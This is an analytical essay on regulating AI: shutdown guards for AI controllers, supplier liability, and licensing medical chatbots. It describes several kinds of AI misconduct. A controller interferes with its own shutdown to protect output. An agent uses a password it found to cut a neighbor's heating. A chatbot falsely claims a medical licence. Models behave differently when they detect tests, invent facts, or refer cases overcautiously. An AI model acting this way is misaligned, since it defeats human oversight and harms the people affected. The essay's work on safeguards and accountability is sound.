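Since nobody can certify the AI controller to a high level, companies usually stop relying on it for safety. The company lets the AI run the reactor and certifies the shutdown system instead. TR 5469 recommends this kind of approach, on the grounds that making a system tolerate failures is better than only improving its model.

Engineers can limit the risk from an AI component in several ways. A monitor can watch the AI and switch to a simpler controller, or cut the power, when something looks unsafe. A safety cage lets the AI choose freely within fixed limits. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed an architecture for Hitachi that allows AI-based controls to run safely in industrial robots (*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion*, 2026).

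If the limits are too tight, the AI does whatever the limiter would have done, and the company gains nothing from it. If they are too loose, the guard acts too late, because a reactor keeps getting hotter for a while after the heat goes off. The shutdown therefore has to act while the reactor can still reach a safe state, which may mean cutting the heat at 180°C to keep the reactor below 200°C.

Using a person as the guard often works less well than people hope. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road. He doesn't understand why his self-driving car is going so slowly, so he takes over.

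Companies can also use several AI models and let them vote. Suppose three models each get a yes-or-no safety decision wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together about once in 3,400 decisions:

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

If all three models learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, they will be wrong together once in 100 decisions, and the vote adds nothing. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition therefore recommends using different teams, data and hardware. It also notes that inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others with a different design, so the true error rate probably lies between 1 in 100 and the rate for fully independent models.

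A conventional shutdown avoids most of this trouble. The calculation for the reactor is simple:

$$0.5 \text{ dangerous demands a year} \times 0.001 = 0.0005 \text{ bursts a year},$$

or one in 2,000 years, which is the risk that the company decided to tolerate. This is a powerful result, because nobody had to understand the AI to get it. The controller could be a neural network that no one can explain, and the engineers would only need to know how often it overheats the reactor.

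How often the reactor overheats also needs monitoring, because it depends on the controller. A controller that learned to increase the yield of each batch by running hotter might overheat the reactor five times a year, which would raise the expected number of bursts tenfold. The shutdown system would also no longer count as low-demand, so its engineers would have to assess it against the hourly failure figures, which look stricter.

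### When the controller affects its own guard

Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the shutdown's ordinary failure rate is valid only if the shutdown is equally reliable when the controller has just overheated the reactor. Engineers normally assume that it is.

Goal-directed misbehavior threatens that assumption. The controller's objective is output, and every shutdown costs output. Suppose that in 5% of dangerous demands, the controller's own conduct has disabled the shutdown. In the other 95%, the shutdown fails once in 1,000 times, as before. The expected number of bursts a year is now

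$$0.5 \times (0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.001) \approx 0.025,$$

or one in about 40 years. That is some 50 times worse than the company planned for. With 1,000 such reactors in operation, the difference is between one burst every two years and 25 a year.

A better shutdown hardly helps:

| Shutdown's own failure rate | Bursts a year if the shutdown is independent | Bursts a year if the controller disables it in 5% of demands |
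|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.025 |

When combined with the controller, a shutdown system on the edge of safety integrity level 3 performs like one at level 1. The company could spend heavily to reach the next level and gain almost no additional safety.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure might be far lower. But even if the controller disabled the shutdown in just one of every 1,000 dangerous demands, the number of bursts would double. Showing by observation that the figure is lower than that would take about 3,000 dangerous demands without interference, and the reactor produces one every two years.

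A *common cause failure* occurs when one event makes two systems fail together. A flood or the failure of a shared power supply can disable both the controller and the shutdown system. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common cause failures in its part on hardware and systems.

A flood that could disable a reactor's safety shutdown is no more likely on a day when the reactor is overheating. An AI controller, however, can advance its objective by disabling the shutdown when the shutdown is about to interrupt production, which is also when people need it. Records from ordinary days would therefore underestimate the risk that the controller disables the shutdown. Past failure rates are also a poor guide if the next model is better at finding ways to reach its objective.

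IEC 61508 has no obvious category for an AI controller that interferes with its own shutdown. The shutdown's hardware did not wear out, and its program may contain no mistake. One could call the controller's conduct a systematic failure, since it comes from the way the developer trained the model, but then there is no probability to put into the formula. The 2025 draft requires engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" in the hazard analysis. This phrase presumably refers to hackers and saboteurs, but "unauthorised" could also cover such a controller, and it would be a good idea for assessors to read it that way.

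The same problem affects TR 5469's level D, which is for AI that cannot affect safety. The report gives a "sandbox", a closed software environment, as an example of adequate separation. Before the Hugging Face breach, an engineer could reasonably have put OpenAI's models in level D because they were running in an isolated test environment. But they belonged at least in level C, where no adequate methods exist for a class III model.

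### Keeping the guard independent

The natural reply is that engineers can make the shutdown independent of the controller. The shutdown can have its own temperature sensor, power supply and valve, and no connection that carries commands from the controller. Its program can be short enough for several people to read, and engineers can restrict changes to its settings to authorized staff, working by hand and on site. Under those conditions, the controller's objective makes little difference, because the controller cannot act on the shutdown.

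This reply is convincing for physical machines. Plants already separate control from protection, for reasons unrelated to AI. An insulin pump can do the same by enforcing a maximum hourly dose that the dosing program cannot change. The method also has an advantage over training a better model, because an outside assessor can inspect wires and valves but has no equally good way to inspect a model's objectives.

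Guards work less well for the agents that have caused most of the known incidents, partly because a guard has to measure the danger. A sensor can detect a temperature of 180°C, but not that a folder of photos belongs to a stranger. Engineers can still block particular actions, such as deleting files outside a project, but these rules cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. Even an insulin pump's dose limit doesn't protect a patient who gets too little insulin.

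A guard also needs a safe state to bring the system to. Cutting the heat makes a reactor safer, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might leave doctors without either copy, and nobody can safely switch off an aircraft's flight controls in the air.

General-purpose agents also have more access than the reactor's controller, which only needs to adjust the heat. People buy these agents because they can use many tools and accounts, and the safeguards are usually programs on the same computers the agent uses. Companies should keep the safeguards on separate machines with separate permissions. But each restriction makes the agent less useful, so there will be constant commercial pressure to loosen them.

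The shutdown can also lose its independence over time. A manager might connect it to the plant's network so that staff can read the temperature from home, and a few years later the company might give the AI controller access to the same network. Each change looks harmless. IEC 61508 requires engineers to reassess safety when they modify a plant, but this works only if they recognize a software update to the controller as a modification that affects the shutdown.

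The standard is also limited in scope. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, property, or the environment. The draft allows companies to use it voluntarily where a failure would have serious economic consequences, but a company whose agent handles spreadsheets has little reason to look at it. The Medicare portal and the Hugging Face database were so unlike a chemical reactor that nobody would have thought to write a safety case for them.

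Where independence matters, proving it takes information from both the developer, which knows how its model behaves, and the plant, which knows what the model is connected to. The developer often does not know about those connections, and the plant cannot see how the developer trained the model or tell whether the next version will behave the same way.

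## What the supplier of an AI component owes

When a machine hurts someone, the company that made one of its parts and the company that assembled the machine can blame each other. Courts have settled such disputes for decades, mostly over presses, furnaces and engines.

### A crushed hand in Memphis

In September 1996 McArthur Davis was working on a press line at a Sharp microwave oven factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Komatsu had made the presses, each with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something breaks it. Another company, Orii, had laid out the line to Sharp's specifications, with a robot inside the area that the last press's light curtain protected, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

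Davis settled with Orii, and a federal judge ruled for Komatsu. The press had not been unreasonably dangerous when it left the factory, and even Davis's expert criticized the line, not the press. On appeal, the federal court asked the state's highest court whether Tennessee law protects the makers of sound parts. It does, according to the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), which adopted section 5 of the Restatement (Third). Under that section, a company that sells a component is liable in either of two situations:

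- The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The rule protects other sellers because the buyer who designs the finished system knows more about it than the seller of a part. If Komatsu were liable for every production line that contained its presses, it would need experts in each customer's business to check the designers' decisions.

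A supplier participates substantially when it plays a real part in the design, for example by designing a component specially for a customer's product at the customer's request, or by helping decide which component suits the product best. Neither building a part to the customer's specifications nor giving technical advice is enough by itself. California judges give jurors the same rule, in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*. In a case that later reached the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the trial judge applied the rule to Fuji, which made a generator's engine but not the generator, and found that Fuji owed no duty to the people who died.

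### Google as a maker of parts

The rule has already come up in a case about an AI model. When Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI over her son's suicide, she also sued Google as a component manufacturer. She alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind the app, and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its design, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Google had also given the company access to its cloud computing. The judge thought this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim of substantial participation and let it go ahead, Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it", according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

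The parties settled before anyone tested these allegations. The case is also unusual because Character.AI's founders had worked on the technology as Google engineers. A typical firm that builds on a model signs up for online access, pays for what it uses and never meets the developer's staff. That is much closer to Komatsu's relationship with Sharp. Computing power and technical support seem like the services that do not count as participation on their own, so a victim would usually have to show that the model was defective.

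### Both companies liable in Europe

The European Union's Product Liability Directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item that is part of a product or connected to it, which covers AI models. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for damage caused by a defective component if the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The component's maker is also liable if its part made the product defective. When both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then dispute how to share it.

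The component's maker has its own defense if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. On the Memphis facts, that defense would probably have protected Komatsu. The Directive has no equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation, so a supplier that helps to install a sound part badly would mainly risk negligence claims under national law.

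### How the AI Act uses product safety law

Unlike the Directive, the EU's AI Act deals with checks before use, and much of it builds on existing product safety laws, such as those for medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an independent body must assess under a law listed in the Act's Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system can also be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. High-risk status brings duties on risk management, training data, documentation and quality control.

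The definition of a safety component therefore matters, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed it. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as convenience, automation or better performance, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

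An insulin pump's low-glucose alarm is a safety component because of its purpose, and its dosing program is one because its failure could harm the patient. A feature that reorders supplies probably isn't a safety component, since the patient can order by hand if it crashes. But if the feature can also adjust the pump, it might learn to slow the insulin so that supplies last longer, which would endanger the patient even though the feature hadn't failed in the ordinary sense. A regulator could call that a malfunction, but a company deciding in advance whether its feature is high-risk would probably consider only crashes.

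For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the Act's requirements apply directly and become part of the product's usual assessment. A maker that could already assess its own product by following official standards can still do so, if standards also cover the AI requirements. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the requirements apply through the industry's own rules. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, including industrial robots, to Section B, and the Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules.

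It also postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, already in force |
| High-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by Annex I product laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

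Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the rule in the first row of the table has not changed. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, so companies have a reason to launch before then. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long for an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

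### Duties along the supply chain

Under the Act, the main duties fall on the provider, and the European Commission's *Article 25* page explains how a company can become one without building anything. If a clinic uses a general-purpose chatbot, which nobody classified as high-risk, to choose insulin doses, it changes the chatbot's purpose. The clinic then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A pump manufacturer that sells a safety component under its own brand is the component's provider, even if another company wrote the software.

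The chatbot's original provider then no longer counts as the provider of the clinic's system, but it must give the clinic technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The clinic would then have a manufacturer's duties as the provider, but no right under this rule to learn how the system fails.

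A company that supplies models, tools or other parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Since the 2026 amendment, authorities can fine companies that break these cooperation rules. The rules take effect with the high-risk rules in December 2027. Until then, a company building a high-risk system has to negotiate any cooperation it needs from suppliers.

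The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which applies whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system with them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model's provider must give firms that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Most open-source models are exempt. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Since July 2026, firms that build on a model have been able to report a provider that breaks these rules through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Outsiders harmed by the finished system cannot use this channel.

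### Whether a general-purpose model is a component

The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, treats models as "essential components of AI systems" that are not systems by themselves. Commercial practice supports this view, since developers sell access to models so that other firms can add an interface, tools and instructions, much as engine makers sell engines to companies that build generators.

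A supplier can make a safe part without knowing the final product. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a company can develop a chip as a "safety element out of context", before any carmaker has chosen it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, for example that a separate circuit will cut the power if the chip stops responding. The carmaker then has to check that its car meets them. A model developer could similarly specify that the model must never hold an administrator's password and that a person must approve every deletion. Any firm building an agent could check both conditions without understanding the model.

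But a chip has a short list of functions, whereas the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", according to Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page. Nobody can write down assumptions for every use, and the dangerous use may be one that the developer did not think of. Sharp could have moved the robot, but an agent's builder that reaches a model only online cannot open it, repair it or test it separately from the developer's servers, and the developer may replace it with a new version.

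Under the American rule, Komatsu escaped liability because Sharp and Orii knew more than it did about the dangerous arrangement. The opposite is true when a model uses a password it happened to find. The developer probably knows more than anyone else about the model's tendency to do this, because it trained the model and has seen it at work for thousands of customers.

A general-purpose model is best treated as a component, but courts should be slow to find it free of defects. If a tendency to get around restrictions follows the model into every product, the defect is in the model rather than in how it was combined with other parts, and the developer should be liable for it. The developer would object that the tendency is harmless in a chat window and became dangerous only when somebody added tools. That objection is fair if the developer sold the model for conversation, but weak if it advertises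 the model for building agents, because adding tools is then the intended use.

The AI Act's label does not determine what a supplier owes when a court decides a compensation claim. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models apply only to the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### A frozen house and three firms

Suppose a developer sells online access to a model. A second firm, the builder, uses the model to make an agent that manages heating. A landlord buys the agent and tells it to cut the heating bill for a block of flats, which shares a boiler with the house next door. The agent finds the password for the neighbor's thermostat in an old email and turns off her heating while she is away in January. The landlord's bill falls, but the neighbor's pipes freeze and burst, causing €40,000 of damage.

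The AI Act would probably have required little here. The agent is not obviously part of a product covered by Annex I, and heating one block is unlikely to fall under Annex III. If the agent is not high-risk, the rule on written agreements does not apply, and the builder gets only the general information that every model provider must supply. The builder might learn from it that the model sometimes uses credentials nobody gave it, if the developer considers this a limitation of the model.

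The neighbor's claim is easier under the Directive if the agent went on the market after the new rules took effect. Her obvious defendant is the builder, as manufacturer of the finished agent. She has to prove that the agent was defective, but she need not work out whether the fault was in the model or in what the builder added. The builder cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, because the builder chose to integrate it.

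She can also sue the developer if she can show that the model was defective and made the agent defective. The developer would argue, and have to prove, that the fault lay in the agent's design, because the builder let the agent read old emails and change thermostats without asking anyone. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

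She has a practical reason to sue both the builder and the developer, because the evidence is in more than one place. The builder probably has records of the commands the agent sent, and the developer may have test results showing how often the model uses passwords it finds. If she sues only the builder, the Directive's disclosure rule does not cover the developer's files.

The landlord is harder to hold liable. It did not make the agent, so she would have to show under national law that it was careless, perhaps by giving the agent access to a mailbox full of old passwords. Petruta Pirvan notes in an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that those laws differ from country to country. The EU has withdrawn a proposal that would have made such claims easier.

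In most American states the neighbor could sue the builder in much the same way, but her claim against the developer would depend on the component rule. If the developer had only sold access to a model and answered support questions, she would have to prove that the model itself was defective. If the developer's engineers had helped the builder adapt the model to heating systems, she could also argue that they substantially participated in the design.

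### Who ends up with the bill

No contract between the three firms can reduce what the neighbor recovers under the Directive. The contracts can decide who bears the loss afterwards. Suppose she collects the whole €40,000 from the builder, and a court would otherwise split the loss equally between builder and developer. Each row of this table adds a new term or event to the ones above it:

| Contract terms | Developer pays | Builder pays | Landlord pays |
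|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | €20,000 | €20,000 | €0 |
| The developer's liability is capped at a year's fees, €6,000 | €6,000 | €34,000 | €0 |
| The builder promises to cover the developer's losses | €0 | €40,000 | €0 |
| The landlord promises to cover the builder's losses | €0 | €0 | €40,000 |
| The builder and the landlord both go bankrupt before paying | €40,000 | €0 | €0 |

With all the promises in force, the landlord pays for everything, although it had the least chance of seeing the problem and could not have fixed the model. The last row shows why a claim against the developer is valuable. If the neighbor could sue only the builder and the builder went bankrupt, she would get nothing.

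National law may refuse to enforce some of these terms, but the Directive explicitly binds a manufacturer to an agreement not to seek repayment from a small software supplier. This helps, for example, a ten-person startup whose code ends up in a carmaker's dashboard. The Directive does not give large model developers the same protection, so whether they can rely on such a waiver depends on national law.

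The contracts also affect whether anyone fixes the model. Suppose 2,000 firms build agents on it, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a €40,000 loss like the neighbor's. The expected loss is

$$2{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 40{,}000 = 800{,}000$$

euros a year. If better training would prevent these losses for a single payment of €500,000, the developer should obviously pay it. But each builder expects to lose only €400 a year and cannot retrain the model, while a developer that has passed every loss to its customers saves nothing by doing so.

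The developer still gains from the fix if customers will pay more for a safer model, as a defender of these contracts would argue. That works for a bank that can test several models and negotiate its own terms, but the landlord probably doesn't know which model its heating agent uses, so it can't choose to pay more for a safer one.

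## AI as a licensed professional

Regulators use product and component rules to assess things people make, and professional licences to assess whoever does the work. They can revoke a licence if the work gets worse. Most people who want to license AI systems have medicine in mind, where a chatbot that questions patients and renews their prescriptions looks more like a junior doctor than an insulin pump.

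### What each part of a licence is for

Patients usually can't tell a good doctor from a bad one until it is too late. Medical licensing spread across the United States in the late 19th century, when patients faced unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, University of Pennsylvania physician Bressman (2026) recounts how the Flexner Report, a 1910 survey of North American medical schools, then pushed states toward common training standards.

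Each part of a modern medical licence deals with a different way for care to go wrong:

- *Training and examination* keep out people who don't know enough, before any patient bears the risk.
- *Scope of practice* limits people to work they have shown they can do. A physician assistant, for example, works under an agreement with a doctor.
- A *supervised period*, such as a residency, brings out faults that an exam misses, like carelessness at the end of a long shift, while a senior doctor can still step in.
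- *Continuing review* catches doctors whose knowledge has gone out of date.
- *Complaints* bring in information from patients and colleagues, who don't have to prove a loss as they would in court.
- *Discipline*, from a reprimand to *revocation* of the licence, protects the next patient and gives other doctors a reason to be careful.
- *Insurance* makes sure there is money for the victim, though the requirement often comes from hospitals and not from the licence itself.

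Each hospital also decides which procedures a doctor may perform there. A national data bank records disciplinary actions, which makes it harder for a doctor who loses a licence in one state to start again unnoticed in another.

### A residency for software

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, written with Ateev Mehrotra, proposed adapting this structure to generative AI. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces the plan part by part:

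| Part of the licence | What it would mean for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Examination | Technical tests of defined skills, as a kind of national board exam for AI |
| Supervised period | A "residency" in accredited health systems |
| Scope of practice | A list of approved functions and patient groups, with a degree of autonomy for each |
| Hospital privileges | A hospital committee decides how to use the system locally and can switch it off |
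| Continuing review | The tests again every year, plus reports on results with patients |
| Discipline | Probation, compulsory patches, suspension or revocation, and a public database of disciplined models |

Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme. Failing that, the FDA could assess systems before release, so that developers don't need separate approval from all 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

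Liability would shift from the doctor and hospital to the developer as the system gains autonomy. Suppose a hospital uses a licensed AI to suggest doses of a blood thinner, and a doctor must approve each one. If a patient bleeds because the dose was too high, the doctor and the hospital are liable. Later the same AI gets permission to renew blood pressure tablets by itself. If it misses a dangerous interaction, the developer is liable, as a doctor would be for malpractice. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025), which summarizes the article for doctors, adds that clear rules of this kind would let a market in AI insurance develop.

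It is fair to hold whoever makes the decision liable for it, but this gives a developer a reason to keep its software under supervision for as long as possible. The developer would sell the same product while leaving malpractice claims to doctors, who may be approving a few hundred suggestions a day and reading few of them closely. It would be better to make the developer share the liability during supervision too.

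Patients could also lose legal protection if the law treats an AI's work as a professional service, like a doctor's. The developer could argue that product liability no longer applies, and the patient would have to show that a competent clinician would have acted differently. That is often easier than finding a flaw in a model, but it would not help a patient harmed by a decision that looked reasonable at the time.

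Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" in an editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. But they thought it left open who would take responsibility for an AI's decisions and whether anyone could build a board with the expertise to judge them.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a rival plan in April 2026. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it would work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. Finally, it would receive a licence for a defined job in that clinic, renewable every year or two. A new federal office would certify systems, and its decisions would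 bind the states. Bergman argues for autonomy because software that only helps doctors can't replace tens of thousands of missing doctors.

### How device clearance differs

Device clearance suits the insulin controllers described earlier, because each does one job and a trial can measure how well it does it. Dattani lists three assumptions behind clearance that generative AI breaks:

1. *The software stays the same.* A maker can get approval for later changes in advance, but it has to describe them, and developers change general-purpose models in ways they can't fully predict.
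2. *The software has a narrow purpose.* A cleared tool might flag suspicious spots on lung scans. A general-purpose model can read the scan, suggest a drug and counsel the patient, and nobody can list every use beforehand.
3. *One manufacturer controls it.* One company may train a model, a second may adapt it for medicine and a third may add tools.

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, but a spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

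Device clearance still has the advantages of applying nationwide and requiring evidence about the particular use before the first sale. Rittenberg and colleagues think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose tools. Licensing makes most sense for systems whose uses are too varied to test one at a time.

### Two bills that would let AI prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, the House bill that would count AI as a "practitioner", would still require AI to go through the FDA's device process and would add state authorization. The bill creates no exam, supervised period or disciplinary board, so the states would have to supply them. No chatbot could qualify until the FDA cleared one. The bill had not left committee by April 2026, according to Bressman.

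The Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, wants states to go much further. Perrone reports that many of the bills introduced in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere follow its template. The latest version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license the company that operates the AI. The company would first get a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which the state could cap the number of patients or require doctors to review cases. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician. The state could fine the company, or suspend its licence if the system's results got worse.

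Other parts of the bill favor companies:

- If the state misses its deadline for a decision, usually 90 days, the applicant gets a provisional licence automatically for up to 90 more days, once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements.
- The state can't adopt a rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do unless two-thirds of an advisory board agree.
- During the provisional period, the bill caps damages for non-economic losses such as pain, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. A retired patient has no wages to lose, so the cap could remove most of the claim.

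An earlier draft, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, gave the decisions to an independent eleven-member board. In the August version, nine members advise a state official, who makes the decisions.

Cicero's best argument is that people will take medical advice from AI whatever legislators do, and that an unlicensed consumer app has no insurance or reporting duties and leaves its users no regulator to complain to. Delaying licences also hurts patients who can't find a doctor. These are strong reasons to have a licence, but they hardly support issuing one automatically. An understaffed agency that fell behind would let unexamined systems treat patients.

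The insurance requirement also needs care, because one flaw in an AI system can injure many patients. The bill gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of adequate cover, "taking into account the scale of patient encounters". Suppose a system treats 100,000 people and a flaw seriously injures one in 10,000. If each of the ten victims has a $1 million claim, that policy would pay less than a third of what the company owes. A human doctor with the same flaw sees perhaps 2,000 patients and would probably not injure any of them because of it.

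### Utah's refill pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic is the nearest thing to a working example, though it is not a licence. Under the agreement, published as Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promises not to enforce certain laws against the company for 12 months and expressly declines to endorse its technology. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and injured patients and third parties keep all their legal remedies.

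Under one clause, the state agrees not to discipline a doctor whose name is on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor has no other role in them and no contact with the patient. So once the AI works alone, no individual would answer to the licensing authority for an ordinary renewal, which weakens the comparison with a licensed professional.

A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers the chatbot's questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. According to Healthesystems, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then review cases monthly.

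Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|
| Recommended renewal in 72 | The first doctor agreed in about 65 or 66, and a first or second doctor in about 70 |
| Passed 28 to a doctor | About 19 were right to pass on, and about 9 were overly cautious |

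In about two of every 100 requests, therefore, neither doctor thought the information the AI had collected justified the renewal. That is encouraging for a first trial, but the method favored the AI. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

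The sample is also too small to reveal rare harm. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase were seriously harmed, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious harm is below about $3/250$, or 1.2%. At a rate just under that limit, renewing 100,000 prescriptions would seriously harm more than 1,000 people.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, who had learned of the pilot only after it was live, asked the state to suspend it immediately. Their chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that the pilot's drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit. The state replied a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that it would not suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It described the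 board's role as advisory and invited the members to review the pilot's data. The state did remove a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list.

That month Bressman, who favors licensing AI, doubted that the pilot was legal, since FDA guidance seems to make the software a device, while Utah and Doctronic treat prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. He also objected that companies were setting their own benchmarks, persuading a state to accept them and promising to study the results later. Utah's case supports this second objection. Doctronic's evidence before launch was a study by its own scientists, which found that the software's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in about 80% of 500 online consultations. The study tested diagnosis, but renewing a prescription mostly requires noticing what has changed since someone else made the diagnosis.

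The state can answer that a pilot like this one is the way to get better evidence. It has also told the board, in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that it is considering physician-style licensing with a "digital residency". Refusing renewals has a downside too, because some patients stop taking their drugs when they can't reach a doctor. But Utah has expanded the experiment faster than the evidence has come in. Doctronic was still in its first phase in August, and in October the state let another company's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

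### A chatbot with a false licence number

Licensing also makes unlicensed work illegal, and Pennsylvania is using that against Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI was at issue in the Garcia case. Security Boulevard's *Is My Robot Licensed to Practice Medicine?* describes the state's allegation that a chatbot called Emilie told an investigator posing as a depressed patient that it was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania. The chatbot allegedly gave a made-up licence number and described prescribing medication as "within my remit as a Doctor". The company says that its characters are fictional and that the app warns users not to rely on them for professional advice.

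The state doesn't have to show that Emilie's advice was bad or that anyone followed it, because pretending to be a doctor is unlawful in itself. That makes this kind of case much easier than a product liability claim. The disclaimer is a weak defence when the chatbot contradicts it, and patients can easily mistake a false licence number for a real one.

The harder question is whether a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor is practicing medicine when it suggests a diagnosis. If so, every general-purpose chatbot probably breaks the law daily. Oregon's narrower rule bans chatbots from using the title "nurse" or similar titles, as Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* explains.

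Lawyers have also tried to use licensing law against AI services. In *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* (2023), an Illinois law firm accused a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" of practicing law without a license. A federal judge dismissed the case because the firm had not shown that the company had harmed it. A state that enforces its own licensing law doesn't have to show that it was harmed.

### Whether an exam predicts conduct

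An exam works for people partly because someone who has one ability usually has related ones. A student who can interpret a blood test after six years of study is very unlikely to invent the result of one. An AI model, however, may answer hard exam questions correctly and still make up a lab value when the record is missing.

Bergman's licensing plan requires a median score on the human exam, while Bressman, who also proposes licensing, thinks passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models that do well on test questions may still invent facts, flatter users or change their answers unpredictably. Bressman's view is more convincing. A useful exam would test for those faults directly, for example with a simulated patient who keeps demanding the wrong drug, or with the same case worded five different ways.

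An AI is also much easier to examine than a person. A doctor might face a dozen simulated patients in an exam, but an AI can be tested on 10,000 overnight, including some with conditions that most doctors never see. That would greatly improve on human licensing if the system behaved the same way with real patients. But a capable model may be able to detect that the patients are simulated and behave differently, so the supervised period would still matter.

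### Updates and copies

A doctor changes slowly and remains the same person, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the new version may be better at most things and worse at one. The Cicero bill avoids the question of whether the new model is still the same licensee by licensing the company, which stays the same legal entity whatever software it runs. This is sensible for deciding who pays, but the state tested the old model's competence, and the results may not hold for the new one.

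Yearly tests are too infrequent for models that change often. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a test each January covers only one of the year's four models. A licensing body could instead repeat the exam before each update, which costs little, and have the new version handle real cases for a while with its decisions going only to reviewers. Small fixes could skip this supervised period. Because it is the expensive part, companies would press to have nearly every update count as a small fix.

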